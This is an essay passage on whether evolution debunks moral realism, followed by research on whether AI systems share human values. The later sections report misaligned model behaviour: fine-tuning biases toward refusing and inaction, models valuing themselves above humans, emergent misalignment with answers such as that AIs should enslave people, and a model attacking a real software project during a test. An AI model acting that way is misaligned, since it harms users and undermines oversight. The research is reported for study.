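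Aliens might also become more moral as they learned more. Practical Ethics' *What intelligent alien life can tell us about morality* (2010) treats it as mildly plausible that scientific progress brings some moral progress, as it arguably has since the industrial revolution. This would not necessarily be good for humans. The most moral civilisations might lose interest in exploring space, leaving the worse ones to visit us. Or their morality might be so far ahead of ours that it permitted, or even required, treatment we would find horrific, much as equal rights for women once horrified many people. The post also considers whether morality might be as particular to humans as our music. The physicist Paul Davies had suggested that a message to aliens should concentrate on Einstein rather than Bach, since they would share our physics but perhaps not our taste. If morality is like Bach, aliens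 who destroyed the Earth would not be wicked, because they would be outside morality.

Richards opposes Ruse and Wilson on this question. He accepts that human morality comes from an evolved capacity, much as Darwin described, but holds that its judgments are objective and bind everyone. He also thinks people cannot even coherently conceive of a fundamentally different moral system, which is a stronger claim than predicting that aliens would agree with us. Suppose explorers found a species that kept its promises, shared its food and, like the people in Darwin's story about bees, considered it a duty to kill its brothers. Richards would have to say either that these creatures shared our basic morality but were mistaken about brothers, or that they had no morality.

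## If our values are an evolutionary accident, are they mistaken?

Explaining what caused a belief doesn't show whether it is justified. If the members of another intelligent species thought they had a duty to kill their brothers, humans could explain that belief by the species' evolutionary history. The other species could explain human disagreement in the same way, and neither explanation would show who was right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people can grasp quantum field theory, although its truths had nothing to do with why human mental abilities evolved.

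Still, learning where a belief came from can take away your reason for holding it. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone slipped you a pill that makes people believe this. The belief may still be true, but you have no reason to trust it until you look it up. In a debunking argument about morality, evolution plays the role of the pill. The argument concludes that moral beliefs are unjustified because their causes had nothing to do with their truth.

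The argument that evolution undermines our values is usually made against moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. A realist thinks slavery would be wrong even if everybody approved of it.

### Street's dilemma

The philosopher Sharon Street made the best-known debunking argument in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She starts from the premise that natural selection has enormously influenced what people value. People nearly everywhere think that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that a kindness deserves one in return. They could have thought the reverse, but a creature that saw kinship as a reason to attack would have left few descendants.

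Street thinks selection shaped simple tendencies in people, like a chimpanzee's apparent feeling that a favour calls for a favour, rather than complete moral judgments. In her view, these tendencies influence the judgments people reach when they reflect. A lioness becomes receptive to a male soon after he has killed her cubs. Street expects that if humans had evolved more like lions, their considered views about infanticide would have been very different.

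A realist then has to explain how selection is related to moral truth. If there is no relation, Street compares our situation to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would arrive only by luck. Since creatures could have had any of a vast number of values, many or most of ours would probably be false. Street thinks reflection can't correct these errors, because people can assess one value only by relying on others, which have the same origins.

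Selection might instead have favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths. Street calls this the tracking account and thinks it is bad science. An animal benefits from noticing a predator because the predator might eat it, but moral truths, as many realists conceive of them, can't affect anybody. She prefers the "adaptive link" account, in which values spread because they led ancestors to behave in ways that helped them reproduce, whether or not the values were true.

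| Judgment | Tracking account | Adaptive link account |
|---|---|---|
| Parents have special duties to their children | It is true, and ancestors benefited from knowing it | Parents who thought so left more descendants |
| Outsiders deserve worse treatment | Hard to explain, since many people now think it false | Ancestors helped relatives and people who might return the help |
| The colour purple is a reason to scream (nobody thinks so) | It is false | Screaming at purple things would not have helped anyone to reproduce |

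The adaptive link account is simpler, because it doesn't need moral truths, and it explains the second row much better. Artiga (2015) defends the tracking account in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, arguing that the three main objections to it are flawed. The tracking account is also more plausible if moral facts are a kind of natural fact. The philosopher David Copp thinks moral truths depend on which rules would enable a society to meet its basic needs, including stable cooperation. If so, selection for cooperation could have led people roughly towards the truth. Street replied that Copp's theory seems plausible to people only because evolution shaped their intuitions about what morality is for.

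### Ruse's argument from contingency

Ruse has a different worry. In 1995 he argued that if morality exists independently of human beings, they might have evolved to miss it completely. Humans who had evolved to hate their neighbours, as in his Dulles example, might be wrong about their duty. Worse, perhaps hatred is everyone's real duty, and evolution has led actual humans to believe they should love their neighbours.

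This argument depends on how easily our beliefs could have been false. Suppose you look at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. Your belief is true, but it would have been false if you had looked five minutes later, so most philosophers would deny that you know the time. If humans could easily have evolved other moral beliefs, even our true moral beliefs may be true only by that sort of luck.

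Street's argument doesn't depend on the possibility that evolution could have given us different values. If every intelligent species were bound to evolve the same values, Ruse would have nothing to worry about, but Street could still ask why the only values evolution could produce happened to be the true ones.

The two arguments support each other. The biologist Jeffrey Schloss doubts that Darwin's moral bees are biologically possible, because a moral sense may require long infant dependence, parental care and many other typically human traits. If he is right, Ruse's argument is weakened, but Street's premise gains support, since human morality would be tied even more closely to human evolution. Contingency also helps Street, because it exposes a weakness in one of the most popular replies to her.

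### Third-factor accounts

Realists can avoid both coincidence and tracking if some third factor explains why people hold certain values and also makes those values correct. David Enoch suggests survival, which he assumes is at least somewhat good. Selection favours beliefs that help creatures survive, so it tends to produce beliefs that favour something good, without any ancestor having to detect goodness.

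Skarsaune's *Darwin and Moral Realism* appeals to pleasure and pain instead, and considers two cases. In the first, pleasure is usually good for whoever feels it, and pain is usually bad. Selection led our ancestors to enjoy nourishing food, sex and the welfare of their children, and therefore to value them. In this case, such things really are good for people because people enjoy them, so evolution made them good for us at the same time as it led us to believe they were.

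In the second case, pleasure is not usually good or pain is not usually bad, so a huge number of everyday beliefs are false, including the belief that a headache is a reason to take an aspirin. Realists would have to admit that people are badly wrong about value, but Skarsaune doesn't see why this admission should embarrass anyone, since it would be true.

Street had anticipated an appeal to pain. She argued that a sensation counts as pain only if the creature feeling it is inclined to avoid it, so its badness depends on an attitude. Skarsaune answers that leading realists such as Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit never denied this. They think the badness of pain is independent of what people *believe* about it, a view that still allows its badness to depend on whether people dislike it.

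Critics often complain that third-factor accounts are circular because they rely on the judgment that survival or pleasure is good, which is just what evolution would have led us to think. Whether this objection is fair is perhaps the hardest question in the debate. Some circularity may be unavoidable, since nobody can check that eyesight is reliable without at some point looking at something. A ban on moral assumptions would also hamper debunkers, who need some idea of what the moral truth might be to argue that people have probably missed it.

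Contingency provides a better objection. Cheating can help a person survive, and people can enjoy jokes at the expense of the helpless. Species with very different moralities could all value survival and pleasure. If Darwin's bees enjoyed killing their brothers, Skarsaune's argument would imply that the killing was, to that extent, good for the bees that did it. It would not settle whether the killing was a duty, or how much their brothers' pain should count.

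Skarsaune accepts that selection may have given people false beliefs about matters less closely connected with pleasure and pain, but thinks its influence there is weaker. Most people he knows, for instance, reject the idea that outsiders deserve worse treatment. His argument is therefore a much better defence of beliefs about what is good for oneself than of beliefs about how to treat others.

### Can reflection correct evolved values?

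Other realists reject Street's premise. Someone who thinks human trafficking is wrong can cite reasons, such as the suffering it causes and the rights it violates. The philosopher William FitzPatrick argues that if these features really do make trafficking wrong, she may believe it is wrong because she has understood why. An evolutionary explanation of her belief would then leave out the most important cause. On his view, Street can't rule this out unless she already assumes that we can't know any moral truths. Her claim that reflection is contaminated doesn't help, since it depends on the same disputed premise.

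FitzPatrick expects that rational bees would reflect too. Their philosophers might ask whether they had good reason to do everything evolution had disposed them to do, and might come to agree with humans about some things.

Street doubts that an ability to grasp moral truths could have arisen as a by-product of evolution. She compares it to the human eye, which is far too intricate to be a by-product. In *Dehorning the Darwinian dilemma for normative realism*, Deem (2016) objects that the comparison begs the question, and that researchers have proposed by-product explanations for many sophisticated mental traits. A realist may not need a special moral faculty, since general reasoning applied to moral concepts could be enough, as it seems to be for philosophy.

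The history of morality offers the realist some support. Michael Huemer argues that humanity has been converging on broadly liberal values because people have come to know the moral truth better. A debunker can reply that even if natural selection can't explain that change, sympathy, better factual knowledge and a demand for consistency might explain it without any moral truths. It is also odd that people took so long to notice a truth as simple as the equal worth of all people.

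Street wrote that her dilemma does not depend on evolution in particular, since any good causal explanation of our values that leaves out moral truth would raise it too. *Contingency, Sociality, and Moral Progress* develops a similar dilemma from the social and psychological factors behind moral change.

The evidence about children weakens the strongest version of Street's premise, because much of morality varies with upbringing. This does little to help the realist, since upbringing is not obviously a better guide to moral truth than natural selection. *Evolutionary hypotheses and moral skepticism* argues that nobody yet has the evidence to choose between debunking and non-debunking accounts of how morality evolved, and that this uncertainty may itself be a reason for scepticism.

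### Does impartial benevolence escape?

Peter Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek think evolutionary explanations debunk some moral beliefs but not others. They defend Sidgwick's principle that one ought to promote everyone's good impartially. They consider people's preference for themselves, their children and their friends suspect because evolution easily explains it. Evolution doesn't seem to explain why anyone would think a stranger's good matters just as much, and they credit that belief to reason.

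Evolution might explain impartial benevolence, though. FitzPatrick imagines small ancestral groups in which people rarely met outsiders. Indiscriminate sympathy would have done little harm and been simpler than sympathy that depended on who deserved it. This benevolence could be the same sympathy, which people have since extended to the whole world for the sake of consistency.

FitzPatrick argues that Singer and de Lazari-Radek discredit partiality by telling a *possible* evolutionary story, and that one can tell a possible story about benevolence too. He doesn't claim that the story about benevolence is true. They could reply that centuries of reflection have uncovered good reasons for benevolence, but a parent could say the same about special duties to her children. The selective argument needs evidence that evolution actually produced one belief and not the other, which it so far lacks.

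Benevolence also requires some idea of what benefits people. *Evolution, Utilitarianism, and Normative Uncertainty* (Mogensen and MacAskill, 2022) observes that common-sense beliefs about well-being seem especially vulnerable to debunking. A utilitarian might then be sure that she ought to promote everyone's good but have no idea what it consists of. Mogensen and MacAskill think her principle could still guide her if she takes account of her uncertainty, for example by weighting an option's value on each view by the probability that the view is true. Suppose she is 10 per cent confident that pain is bad and 90 per cent confident that it doesn't matter. Relieving pain is still worth doing, because on her view it might do good and can't do harm. The method would give her no guidance about pain if she thought it equally likely to be good or bad, and to the same degree.

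### Disagreeing with creatures that never existed

Mogensen thinks most debunking arguments fail. One reason is that biologists distinguish the evolutionary causes of a trait from the causes that operate within an individual's life, and the two kinds of explanation are compatible. Even if moral truth doesn't help explain why a tendency spread among our ancestors, it may help explain how someone today reasoned her way to a moral conclusion.

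He worries more about contingency, the possibility that human morality is like the whale's horizontal tail, and he connects it with the problem of disagreement. If two equally skilled doctors read the same scan and reach opposite diagnoses, each has reason to be less confident. The "brute disagreement" he expects between species would give humans the same reason for doubt. We haven't met another intelligent species that disagrees with us, but that seems to be an accident with no bearing on which side would be right.

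*Evolution and Moral Disagreement* argues that if human evolution had gone only slightly differently, people would have held much the same moral beliefs as they do now. If it had gone very differently, the resulting creatures might well disagree with us, but the paper argues that their disagreement need not trouble us because they would not be our equals as judges of the question.

The second part is weaker. Humans need a reason other than disagreement to dismiss an intelligent termite as a poor judge of ethics. They might point out that it lacks sympathy for individuals, but the termite might answer that attachment to their own children makes humans biased. It is hard to see how either side could settle the matter without relying on its own values.

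### Value that depends on valuing

Street responds to her dilemma by giving up realism but keeping moral truth. Her example is constructivism, the view that a person has a reason to do something if she would still think so after testing all her values against each other and the facts. People can still be wrong on this view, as someone who thinks outsiders matter less would be if that belief did not survive the test. There is no coincidence to explain, because evolution and other causes shaped people's values, and what is true about value depends on those values. Life began to value things, Street writes, "not because it was recognizing anything" but because creatures that valued certain things tended to survive.

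The drawback of this view is that a bee that still wanted to kill its brothers after reflection would be right about what it had reason to do. Humans could try to stop it, but they could not truthfully tell it that it had overlooked anything. The same would be true of a perfectly consistent human sadist. Some people will find this harder to believe than the idea that evolution led us to moral truth by luck.

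Yudkowsky discusses the apparent coincidence in *The Gift We Give to Tomorrow*, a dialogue about how natural selection, which is indifferent to suffering, could have produced creatures capable of love. One speaker finds this marvellous. The other replies that parental love, friendship and even altruism have ordinary evolutionary explanations, and that the result looks miraculous only to someone who judges it by the values that evolution produced, since anyone who judges by those values will naturally approve of them.

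The first speaker still finds it remarkable that evolution led people to praise love instead of hate. The second says this assumes that even a "ghost of perfect emptiness", a mind with no values, would prefer love. No argument could persuade such a mind, because every argument for love relies on some other value the mind also lacks. The speakers agree to call love a moral miracle, meaning it is astonishing by the standards of human morality but unsurprising as a physical event.

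Yudkowsky's ghost is a weak objection to moral realism, because realists can accept that some minds would never care about moral truths. A mind that accepted no rules of inference would be unmoved by a proof in arithmetic, and that doesn't make arithmetic a matter of human attitudes. The ghost is a better objection to the hope that reasoning could lead a mind with no values to kindness.

Dale and Saad consider what debunking arguments imply for the values of AI systems. Developers often aim to match human preferences, but if evolution has distorted some of those preferences, they may be the wrong target. Constructivism may not solve this problem, because people might change their values on reflection once they learned where those values came from. But Dale and Saad think it would be dangerous for a powerful AI to revise its values whenever it met a clever debunking argument. They would rather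 it changed too little, so long as people could correct it later. They suggest giving power to a "parliament" of AI systems with different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. They acknowledge that this would suit decisions that can wait, but not urgent ones such as those made when driving on a motorway.

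## Do artificial minds acquire human values without our history?

People can now ask machines, which natural selection did not produce, what they value. The dispute about modules and learning has led to opposite predictions about such machines. Yudkowsky, who drew heavily on evolutionary psychology, expects artificial minds to lack human values unless someone deliberately puts them there. Cannell, who thinks people learn nearly all their mental abilities, expects a general learner trained on human data to develop a mind much like ours.

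### The space of possible minds

In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008), Yudkowsky pictures every possible mind as a point in a vast space. All humans fit into a tiny dot, because members of a sexually reproducing species can't differ much. Artificial intelligences could be almost anywhere else. He thinks the term "AI" is about as informative as a word for everything that isn't a duck, and that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia.

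His argument is partly arithmetical. A trillion bits can specify about 2 to the power of a trillion different minds, so any claim about all of them has that many chances to be false. This is a good reason to distrust statements that begin "every intelligent being would", but a poor guide to the minds people will actually build, because developers don't pick designs at random, just as writers don't pick letters at random.

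The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent pursues for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis, and by intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A highly intelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. An alien would have evolved, so it might well care about food, injury or its offspring, and a social alien might resent free-riders, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these things.

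Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple mind may have no room for complicated goals, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. His view is compatible with the existence of moral truths, and even with the idea that anyone who fully understood them would act on them, because a machine could be superb at planning and still lack the ability to understand them fully.

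The thesis concerns what is possible, but Bostrom thinks one can often predict what a particular system will want. A system built by competent designers will want what they intended, and a digital copy of someone's brain may inherit that person's motives. Language models learn from what people have written, so they might also inherit some human motives, though less directly than a brain copy would.

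### How close is close enough?

Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that a very powerful artificial mind could ruin the future if it lacked just one of several components of human values, even if it had all the others. A mind with every human value except our dislike of repetition might work out the best possible experience and then replay it until the end of time. Another might want the feeling of making discoveries but not care whether it had discovered anything.

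The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from his series on otherness and control in the age of AI, replies that this argument also applies to differences between humans. If small differences in values become catastrophic once a powerful mind pursues them to the limit, most people should fear each other's ideal futures too. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss or with life in a convincing simulation, both of which Yudkowsky uses as examples of disaster.

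Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion, because he thinks a great many humans would do far better with the future than a machine that wanted only paperclips. If he is right, some differences in values must be tolerable, and anyone making the argument must explain which ones are not. An AI might still differ from us much more than we differ from each other, so the objection weakens the claim that values must match exactly without showing that any AI's values would be close enough.

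### Cannell's opposite prediction

Cannell argued in 2015 that training data matters far more than the learner's starting point. A general learner becomes a visual system if it trains on images and a game player if it trains on Atari games. He thought that a general learner trained in the real world, with something like a human body, would develop something like a human mind. He expected developers to use general learning methods similar to the brain's and train them on much the same information people learn from, and therefore to build minds similar to ours.

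He was broadly right about the method, since the leading AI systems are large neural networks that get most of their abilities from general training procedures. His prediction about values is less certain, even on his own theory, because a machine may lack the innate reward circuits he thinks infants start with.

Cannell recognised that developers would still have to work out how to give a machine good values. He suggested studying how children acquire theirs and raising AIs in simulated worlds, where people could safely check the results. He and Yudkowsky therefore agree that good values take deliberate work, but they disagree about how unlike humans a machine will be if developers only train it on human data.

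### Why language models are an imperfect test

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, a stage called pre-training. Its developers then train it further, or fine-tune it, often on people's ratings of its answers, so that it is helpful and refuses dangerous requests. Models trained this way don't cleanly test either prediction, because people with our evolutionary history wrote the text, and fine-tuning is itself an attempt to give the model human values.

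Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the pessimistic prediction in 2025, in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They answer the question *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?* by comparing a language model to an actress who learns to predict each of the drunks in a bar. She may become very good at acting drunk, but she doesn't get drunk, and her predictions would suffer if she did. They argue that people can predict an angry friend partly by becoming a little angry themselves, because human brains are so alike. A language model starts out unlike everyone it has to predict, so it can't use this method.

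*If AIs are trained on human data*, another part of the supplement, concedes that training on human text makes human concepts more prominent in an AI's thinking, and that some of the AI's drives might even be vaguely related to those concepts. But it argues that "this doesn't help much", because the AI would have to care about the right things in exactly the right way.

The analogy shows that a good predictor need not share the feelings it predicts, but it works less well for fine-tuning, in which developers train the model to play one character consistently. The actress had a personality before she walked into the bar, whereas anything a language model has behind its character must also have come from training. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that someone would have to argue, not assume, that the inner workings come to resemble the outward character. That is a reasonable demand, and researchers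 can partly meet it by checking whether a model still behaves in character when circumstances change.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017), by contrast, learned the game of Go without human text, entirely by playing against itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It rediscovered standard sequences that human players had worked out over centuries, then played other moves in place of some of them. Self-play could teach it good moves because the rules of Go reward the same moves whoever is playing, but the rules don't reward patience with a beginner.

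Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind (2017) trained pairs of simple agents that earned rewards by collecting apples in a video game. Each agent could also fire a beam that temporarily removed the other from play. The agents mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful and learned to fire more often when apples were scarce. This looks like human conflict over resources, although the agents were rewarded only for collecting apples. Artificial agents can therefore come to behave like humans without human data, but only as far as their rewards favour it. These agents are too simple to show what a highly intelligent system would come to value if it learned in this way.

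### Do language models judge as people do?

Language models answer many moral questions roughly as people do. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that larger models match human moral and political values more closely, and that researchers can identify the different moral foundations in a model's internal activity. But it also cites findings that models' verdicts on particular cases do not always fit the principles they endorse, and that models adjust their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking.

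*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) compared many models with a nationally representative human sample. The models relied on the moral foundations differently from people and from each other, and the differences were larger for more capable models. This is some evidence against the view that better learning from human text brings a model steadily closer to human morality.

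In 2025, Vanessa Cheung and colleagues made a more detailed comparison in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*. They gave 22 dilemmas to several models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than the people. When saving more lives or doing more good conflicted with a moral rule, the models showed a stronger "omission bias" than the people did, meaning they were more inclined to recommend doing nothing.

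404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people answering questions about helping others chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The four models it describes also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 per cent of the time when it required only carrying on as before. They also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. In dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts, asking about not doing something instead of doing it changed people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points and the models' answers by between 9.8 and 33.7 points.

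These biases seem to come from fine-tuning. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the chatbot version of Meta's Llama 3.1 showed them, but the version that had only been pre-trained did not. In this case, the model departed from human judgment when developers tried to make it behave well, not when it learned from human text. This gives some support to Cannell's emphasis on data. But the result covers only one family of models, and a model without these two biases could still differ from people in other ways.

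In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested omission bias with 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, a friend is ready to kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. The first question is whether to have the friend do it, and the second is whether to stop him when he is about to do it. Answering "no" both times means the deer suffers in one case and dies quickly in the other, so the answers reflect a preference for not intervening rather than a view about the deer. The table shows how often models answered this way. A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets.

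| Family | Smaller model | "No" to both | Larger model | "No" to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion parameters | 55.0% | 27 billion parameters | 29.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 49.1% | 70 billion | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 9 billion | 27.4% | 27 billion | 16.5% |

Larger models did better in every family. Of the two commercial models in the study, GPT-4o mini answered "no" to both questions in 45.0 per cent of pairs and Gemini 2.0 Flash in only 6.3 per cent. But Gemini had the opposite problem in 22.7 per cent of pairs, recommending action whichever way the question was put. Lee and colleagues also found that models contradicted themselves less when prompted to consider moral principles before answering.

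The percentages are higher than they would be in ordinary use. Lee and colleagues had an AI answer 657 pairs from the standpoint of five moral philosophies, and kept only those on which the philosophies clearly disagreed. Omission bias averaged about 30 per cent on the pairs they kept and 12 per cent on a sample of those they dropped. They did not test people on the same pairs, so the study can't show how closely the bias resembles that of humans.

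A smaller comparison, *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues, 2026), gave ChatGPT and Claude 12 dilemmas that 1,675 Iranian bilinguals had answered in earlier studies. Here too, both models sometimes followed a rule and sometimes chose the best outcome, depending on the story. This counts against the popular idea that a machine will decide only by the number of lives saved.

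### Do they have stable preferences?

A model could make individual judgments that sound human without having consistent preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested for consistency by asking 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders to reduce the effect of presentation on the models' choices.

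They then tried to fit the choices with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the model prefers it. Because choices vary, each outcome gets an average utility *m* and a variance *v*. The probability that the model picks outcome 1 over outcome 2 is

Φ[(*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √(*v*₁ + *v*₂)]

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick the better outcome about 84 per cent of the time. The better this formula fits the actual choices, the more nearly the model behaves as if it had one underlying ranking.

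The fit improved as models grew larger. The researchers also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, while the largest models produced them in less than 1 per cent. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that AIs already have value systems, and that these can include undesirable values. In some cases, models valued themselves above humans.

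Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubt that a consistent ranking of a fixed list is enough. A model that prefers a city with clean air to one with good museums should also prefer a city with even cleaner air to the one with good museums. To test this, Ajayi and colleagues wrote seven versions of 100 of the earlier outcomes, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A model passed a comparison if making the outcome more attractive never made the model less likely to choose it.

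| Version of GPT-5.4 | Passed without reasoning first | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The largest model was not the most coherent, and time to reason made more difference than size. The test is strict because each probability comes from 20 answers, so a single stray answer can turn a pass into a failure. But a model that ignored the improvements and chose the outcome equally often in all seven versions would also pass. The result suggests that the ranking is a less reliable guide to new cases than a person's settled values would be, though it doesn't refute the finding that models rank a fixed list consistently.

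### Do they act on their preferences?

People usually make some effort to get what they value. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether AI models do too. They first worked out how seven models ranked outcomes such as saving lives in different countries or adopting particular policies. The rankings predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices the researchers had set aside for checking. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a supposed competition. The researchers told the model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome it had ranked high or low. Other AI models judged the entries without seeing this promise.

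| Change to the prompt | How often the changed version won |
|---|---|
| A high-ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| An added appeal for effort | 76.8% |
| A harmful outcome instead of no outcome | 40.5% |

A rate of 50 per cent would mean the change made no difference, so the promise of a preferred outcome had no detectable effect. The models could produce better work, since a plain appeal for effort improved it. They also did worse when success would lead to a kind of harm their developers had probably trained them to avoid. So consequences could affect their work, but their own rankings of outcomes apparently did not.

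A person who would rather save pandas than pigeons might still write much the same grant abstract for either, especially if she doubted that the sponsor existed. The experiment shows that the rankings did not work as incentives, but they may still affect behaviour in other ways. Zhou and Ackerman cite another study in which models' preferences predicted the charities they recommended and the requests they refused.

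Moral judgments can also fail to guide action. The UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that a model had attacked a real software project during a test, although it often called such attacks harmful when researchers asked about them separately. Some people also do things they know are wrong. Because judgment and action can differ, questionnaires and dilemmas, which provide most of the evidence about models' values, can't establish how models will behave.

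### Do trained values hang together?

A value that developers manage to instil in a model may be a habit limited to situations like those used in training, or it may be part of a general character. The most striking evidence for something like a character comes from Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the assistant did not mention to the user. The model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming. On a selected set of open-ended questions, it gave malicious or anti-human answers about a fifth of the time, for example that AIs should enslave people. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

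Training on insecure code did not make the model malicious when the user in the examples asked for the code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The effect apparently depended on the suggestion that the assistant was deceiving someone. One plausible explanation is that different vices often appear together in human writing, where a character who betrays people in one way tends to betray them in others. A model that had learned this pattern might adopt the other vices when trained in one. If so, it has inherited some of the structure of human moral thought from text, but that structure can support a bad character as easily as a good one.

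Good conduct can spread as well. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic describe training older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This reduced the models' own misconduct in a test built around fictional dilemmas to almost nothing, although giving advice is quite different from resisting temptation. Training them on stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped. Training a model instead on cases resembling the test raised its test score but did not improve its behaviour in separate audits.

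Mazeika and colleagues had some success with a different method, training a model's preferences to match those of a citizen assembly. This reduced the model's political bias, and the change carried over to situations outside the training.

These successes may not be typical. Writing in December 2026 for Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, Jack Lindsey said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Human character also varies with circumstances, but a child's moral training builds on feelings such as sympathy and guilt, which she carries into situations nobody prepared her for. Researchers have not established whether current models have anything that serves the same function.
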